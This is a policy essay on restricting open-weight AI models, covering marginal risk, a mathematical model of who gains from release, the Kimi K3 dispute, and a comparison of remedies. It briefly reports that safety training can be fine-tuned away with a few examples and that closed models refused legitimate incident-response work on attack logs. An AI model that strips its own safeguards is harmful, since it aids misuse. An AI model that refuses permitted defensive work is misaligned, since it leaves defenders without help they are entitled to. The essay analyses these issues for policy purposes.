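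Suppose an American developer had wanted to publish a model as good as Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into corporate networks. In early August 2026 nobody could download anything comparable, so the marginal risk would have been large. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the British government's tests. The marginal risk of publishing the American model would then have fallen steeply, although the model was the same. Some risk would have remained, because the tests did not cover writing exploits, and the American model might still have been far better at that.

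Whether governments should restrict a release also depends on who would use the model. A state with its own AI laboratories gains little from one more open model, while an amateur who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards may gain a great deal.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises an amateur's chance of completing an attack by at most five percentage points over the best model already available. Seven successive releases from different companies could raise that chance from 10 to 45 per cent without any company breaking the rule. Each company could truthfully tell the regulator that its competitor's last model was almost as dangerous. The regulator could add a fixed limit of, for example, 25 per cent, but only domestic companies would have to obey it. Once a foreign developer passed the limit, domestic companies could again argue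 that holding back their own models prevented nothing.

### Three reasons to restrict release

Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. A developer that only hosts a model can shut off access the same day if someone discovers that it can help design a pathogen. When evaluators are unsure what a model can do, the developer therefore has a reason to delay releasing the weights, since it can still publish them later.

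The best argument against waiting to release a model is that waiting only helps until someone else publishes a similar one. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months, so an American developer that withholds a model usually delays the spread of its abilities by months. This argument is weakest for a model far ahead of anything public, because nobody knows when a rival will match it. A developer can also permanently lose control of a closed model, because anyone who steals the weights can keep them.

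A second reason is that users can remove an open model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024), who undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack also worked on Meta's open Llama 2. The paper concludes that a government does not address the underlying weakness if it restricts only the distribution of weights.

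That seems to understate the difference. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and ban the customer, but nobody checks what people do with weights on their own computers. Commey's better reply is that removable safeguards still deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. In his illustrative figures, the safeguards prevent 62 per cent of casual misuse and make the model 13 per cent less useful to defenders. But one skilled person can remove the safeguards and post the altered weights for everyone else, so the safeguards could deter much less misuse than his figures suggest.

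The last reason to restrict release is that open weights could help rivals. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China's deficit in computing power under the chip controls as large and growing. If an American company released the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations, a Chinese competitor could use it without finding the scarce chips needed to train its own, and could distil it more efficiently than a hosted model.

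This argument is strong only for American models that are well ahead of the best Chinese open ones, because Chinese developers already have models as good as or better than ordinary American ones. American companies mostly keep their best models closed for commercial reasons, so a ban would matter more if one of them decided to publish its strongest model.

### Foreign substitutes and lost tools

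Opponents of restriction point out that an American ban would not bind the Chinese company Moonshot. An August article on Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would move users to Chinese ones, and that export controls can gain time but no longer decide who leads in AI. Competitors quickly exploited the June order against Anthropic. According to Lawfare, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open weights to customers who wanted to control their own fate.

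But foreign substitutes may not remain available. China's draft rules would license open releases automatically, but officials could later refuse the licences. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that President Xi Jinping's list of principles in a July speech included both open source and "security and controllability". Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. If Beijing stopped open releases of the strongest models, an American restriction would delay the spread of their abilities for much longer than it does now. Each government therefore has more reason to restrict release if it expects the other to do the same.

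Restricting open weights also takes tools away from defenders. Commey recounts that after the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, and that closed commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead. Running it on their own servers also kept the stolen credentials and other evidence away from outside companies.

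Supporters of restriction can reply that vetted defenders could get such access without public release. Commey suggests giving identified responders an emergency mode on hosted models, or an unpublished model that they run themselves. That would probably have been enough for Hugging Face, but it would do less for the thousands of volunteers who maintain small, widely used pieces of software, because no model developer is likely to vet them all. Nobody has measured how often closed models refuse legitimate defensive work, so it is unknown how much restricting open weights would hinder defenders.

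### Countries that rely on open models

Most countries cannot train a leading model or easily host one. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries. Customers could rent AI chips in 30 of them. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, compared with 52 in the rest of the world.

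A health ministry in another country can send its patients' data to a foreign company or download a model and adapt it to local languages and rules. The paper argues that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, such users will turn to informal copies or unsupervised providers. Very large models are of limited use to them because they need so much hardware. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for hosting K3. Restricting only the largest open models would therefore do these countries less direct harm, but they would also lose the smaller models that developers distil from the largest ones.

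It is less clear whether relying on Chinese models makes a country dependent on China. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the models to the cheap telephone networks that Huawei and ZTE built across the developing world with Chinese state credit. The United States later had to pay to remove such equipment from its own rural networks. Approved costs have reached $4.98 billion, and the work is unfinished.

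Sharma accepts that the comparison fails for the weights, since a country can keep and copy them forever. She thinks the dependence comes from the chips, cloud services and trained engineers around them, and above all from needing the next release. Alibaba gives Qwen away to attract customers to its cloud business, and Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement to use K3. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, but it withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, which showed American leverage at least as clearly as Chinese leverage.

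Sharma says that a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is, for now, still free to choose its supplier. Developers in Southeast Asia deliberately build on both American and Chinese models to keep that choice, and an American ban on open releases would remove the American option. She and Hedlin both conclude that Washington should back American open models, with Sharma adding affordable computing power and financing and Hedlin stressing safer design.

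These countries also have reason to be cautious. Their hospitals and power companies are as exposed as anyone's to attackers who use open models, and many have less money to replace old equipment. They have no say when a company in Beijing or California publishes weights.

### A model of who gets delayed

Commey has built a mathematical model of these trade-offs. He divides users into three groups:

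- **Sophisticated adversaries**, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who can steal weights, distil a hosted model or find a foreign substitute.
- **Opportunistic adversaries**, who misuse a model only if it is easy to get.
- **Defenders** spread across many organisations, who often lack the money or contacts to find a substitute.

If the developer withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each get a substitute after a random wait. Commey assumes that a group's chance of getting one, if it has not already done so, stays constant over time. The probability that it still has no substitute after *t* years is then e^(−λt), where λ is its yearly rate. The expected gain from immediate release, measured at that date, is

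gain = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group.

In his baseline, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, with an average wait of 1.05 years, and defenders at a rate of 0.70, with an average wait of 1.43 years. After a year, 39 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would still have no substitute, so release would help the defenders more if the model is equally useful to both. His main result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders whenever the adversaries find substitutes faster.

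The result depends on how useful the model is to each side. Commey's baseline assumes it is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, release helps adversaries more than defenders if it happens in the first seven months, and defenders more after that. Opportunistic adversaries have almost no other way to get a substitute, so they gain nearly all of the model's value to them whenever it is released.

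A faster gain for defenders does not by itself justify release. Commey adds up the benefits and harms of each policy over time, discounting later years at a rate of 0.35. In the simplest version, let *b* be everything else that release achieves (the gains to defenders and other users, minus casual misuse and irreversible losses) as a share of the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with the model from the first day. Release becomes the better choice when their rate of finding substitutes exceeds

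λ = 0.35 × (1 − b) / b

If *b* is 40 per cent, release is better when adversaries would otherwise wait less than 1.9 years on average, and if *b* is 20 per cent, less than about nine months. If *b* is negative, because casual misuse or permanent losses outweigh the benefits, withholding is better however short the wait. If *b* is above 100 per cent, release is always better.

Commey also used a computer model to compare four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal safeguards. Under his baseline assumptions, the head start did best, followed closely by release with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards did best in 44 per cent, the head start in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and release with minimal safeguards in 7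 per cent.

Commey chose the ranges himself, so these percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access won in 8 per cent of cases when he narrowed the ranges and 32 per cent when he widened them. It won in 2.5 per cent of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and 38 per cent in the highest quarter.

Commey assumes that the two groups' waits for a substitute are independent, which fits the events of 2026 badly. When Moonshot publishes a model, both groups get a substitute on the same day, so an American developer that still withholds an equivalent model delays neither by much. Commey's analysis is more useful for abilities that no open developer has matched, where theft and distillation are the main alternatives and defenders are unlikely to use either.

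### The dispute over Kimi K3

The American argument over open weights intensified when Moonshot announced K3 in July. On 20 July Axios reported that the administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open models, though officials then distanced themselves from the report. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but would examine whether Chinese developers had stolen from American ones. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) quotes him as saying that if they had, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July.

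Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning the government against broad restrictions on open models. Many signatories had an interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, and Microsoft rents out computing power for the same purpose.

The best-known case against open weights came from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI. He is quoted by ICLE, a law and economics research centre that opposes restrictions. Ball called open models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in better ones. He also predicted that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

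Truth on the Market replies that Ball's claim is inconsistent. If customers still pay a premium for the best models, free ones are little threat to investment, and if they stop paying, they have decided that the premium is not worth it. But free models can threaten investment even when customers value the best models highly. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $400 million a month, after running costs, until a free equivalent appears. If that takes six months, the developer earns $2.4 billion and loses money. If it takes nine months, the developer makes a profit. American laboratories are still spending heavily, which suggests that investors expect the lag to be long enough.

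Ball's prediction about the state is weaker, because private companies have reasons to give models away. According to the same commentary, a company can profit by making a product free if that raises demand for something else it sells, such as chips or cloud services. And people who fear dangerous abilities are arriving too fast may welcome slower investment.

According to the commentary, a more plausible argument comes from trade policy, where critics accuse Chinese companies of dumping cheap products on the American market. Bessent's slogan, "open source is not open season on American IP", fits that argument better than one about safety. A trade sanction for copying would not restrict a dangerous model that was developed without copying.

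Tech Policy Press agrees with the industry campaign that a ban on open weights would be a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign went too far. It says developers of open models, like developers of closed ones, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

### What Washington had done by December

According to Sharma, every restriction on Chinese models that Congress had enacted by September concerned the government's own purchases. The annual defence bill of December 2025, for instance, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. When she wrote, the administration was reportedly still considering whether to put Moonshot on the Entity List and whether to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

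The measures it is known to have taken since then concern chips. They are the November rule on rented computing power and the listing of Megaspeed and other suspected intermediaries. In early December, Americans could still publish, download and share open weights. Rhodium Group described American policy that week as falling between a deal with China and stricter chip enforcement.

A general ban on downloads might also fail in court. The main sanctions statute has an exemption for "informational materials" that helped TikTok defeat a ban in 2020. Vagle also considers it unclear whether weights are protected speech.

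### Comparing the remedies

Banning the publication of open weights is only one option. The table shows which premise of the circumvention argument each option would weaken if it worked.

| Remedy | Premise it would weaken | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, with power to refuse | Published weights are beyond the law; ability moves below the threshold | Foreign developers |
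| Staged release | Ability spreads soon enough to matter | Defenders who are slow to act |
| Weights that resist retraining | Ability moves below the threshold | Anyone who can defeat the protection |
| Duties on hosting companies | Published weights are beyond the law; models run on uncontrolled hardware | Private copies and small models |
| Procurement bans | None | Everyone outside government |
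| Limits on distillation | Ability moves below the threshold; it spreads soon enough to matter | Open teachers and independent progress |
| Controls on chips and chip rental | Ability spreads soon enough to matter; models run on uncontrolled hardware | Existing and small models |

Open weights have to be tested before the first download. Just Security points out in an earlier article that ordinary export controls would require developers to check who their customers are, which is incompatible with open access. A licensing body could therefore only approve or refuse the whole release. The existing American tests are officially voluntary, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questions how voluntary they are. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's model even though the company had shown it to the government before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Conner (2026), in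 *The Many Open Questions*, called the framework a de facto licensing system.

**Staged release** has a long history. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, 264 days after announcing it, whereas Moonshot published K3's weights after eleven days. What matters is whether defenders finish their work before adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. Commey derives the probability of this as

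μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the yearly rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. His baseline values are 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ. A head start as long as GPT-2's delay would then succeed 66 per cent of the time and one of four months about 50 per cent. Two weeks, the delay that Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3, would succeed only 9 per cent of the time, even if defenders had the model throughout. No head start, however long, would do better than 72 per cent, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first.

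**Weights that resist retraining** would be the most attractive remedy, since people could download a model for honest work but not restore its dangerous abilities. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the UK AI Security Institute found that current methods cannot prevent such retraining, and that a few dozen training examples can remove the safeguards in minutes. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel are more hopeful about technical safeguards, but want governments to combine them with new standards and better preparation for attacks.

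**Duties on hosting companies** would work best for models like K3, which most businesses have to rent from a cloud provider. If American companies became liable for hosting Chinese models, they would probably soon stop offering them, and their customers would lose some cheap and useful products. A criminal gang could still run a private copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes building controls into chips to report or limit large workloads. These controls would also cover private data centres, but only as owners replaced their existing chips.

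Procurement bans can keep an untrusted model out of a ministry or a weapons programme. They make sense as protection against hidden flaws and foreign influence, which are different problems from the spread of dangerous abilities.

Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that limits on distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Fedasiuk thinks the government should target fraud, meaning the false accounts and intermediaries that developers use to collect a closed model's answers. ICLE similarly wants more attention to cloud services, identity checks and monitoring, and less to denying chips.

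Khawam proposed tougher penalties in an earlier article for Just Security. He would put the laboratories responsible on the Entity List, impose financial sanctions on them, and add them to two lists of companies linked to the Chinese military, one of which restricts American investment and the other Pentagon contracts. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* explains that officials need "specific and articulable facts" to put a company on the Entity List, and would then deny licences by default for any item subject to the regulations. Listing a company like Moonshot would add less than it seems to, because the company already needs a licence for advanced chips and published weights are not subject to the regulations.

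Penalties also require evidence. According to a separate article on Just Security, the public record does not show how important distillation is to any particular Chinese laboratory. A bill in Congress would require officials to determine this case by case. If distillation contributes little, even perfect enforcement would barely lengthen the lag. Enforcement also would not stop developers from learning from open models, because the owners of those models have already given permission.

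Controls on chips and chip rental fit the principle in Khawam's later article that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The US government can put conditions on American chips without deciding whether weights are speech, and it can do so both before a developer publishes a model and when someone later wants to run thousands of copies.

The same controls hardly affect small models, which developers can distil cheaply from an open teacher and run on a gaming card.
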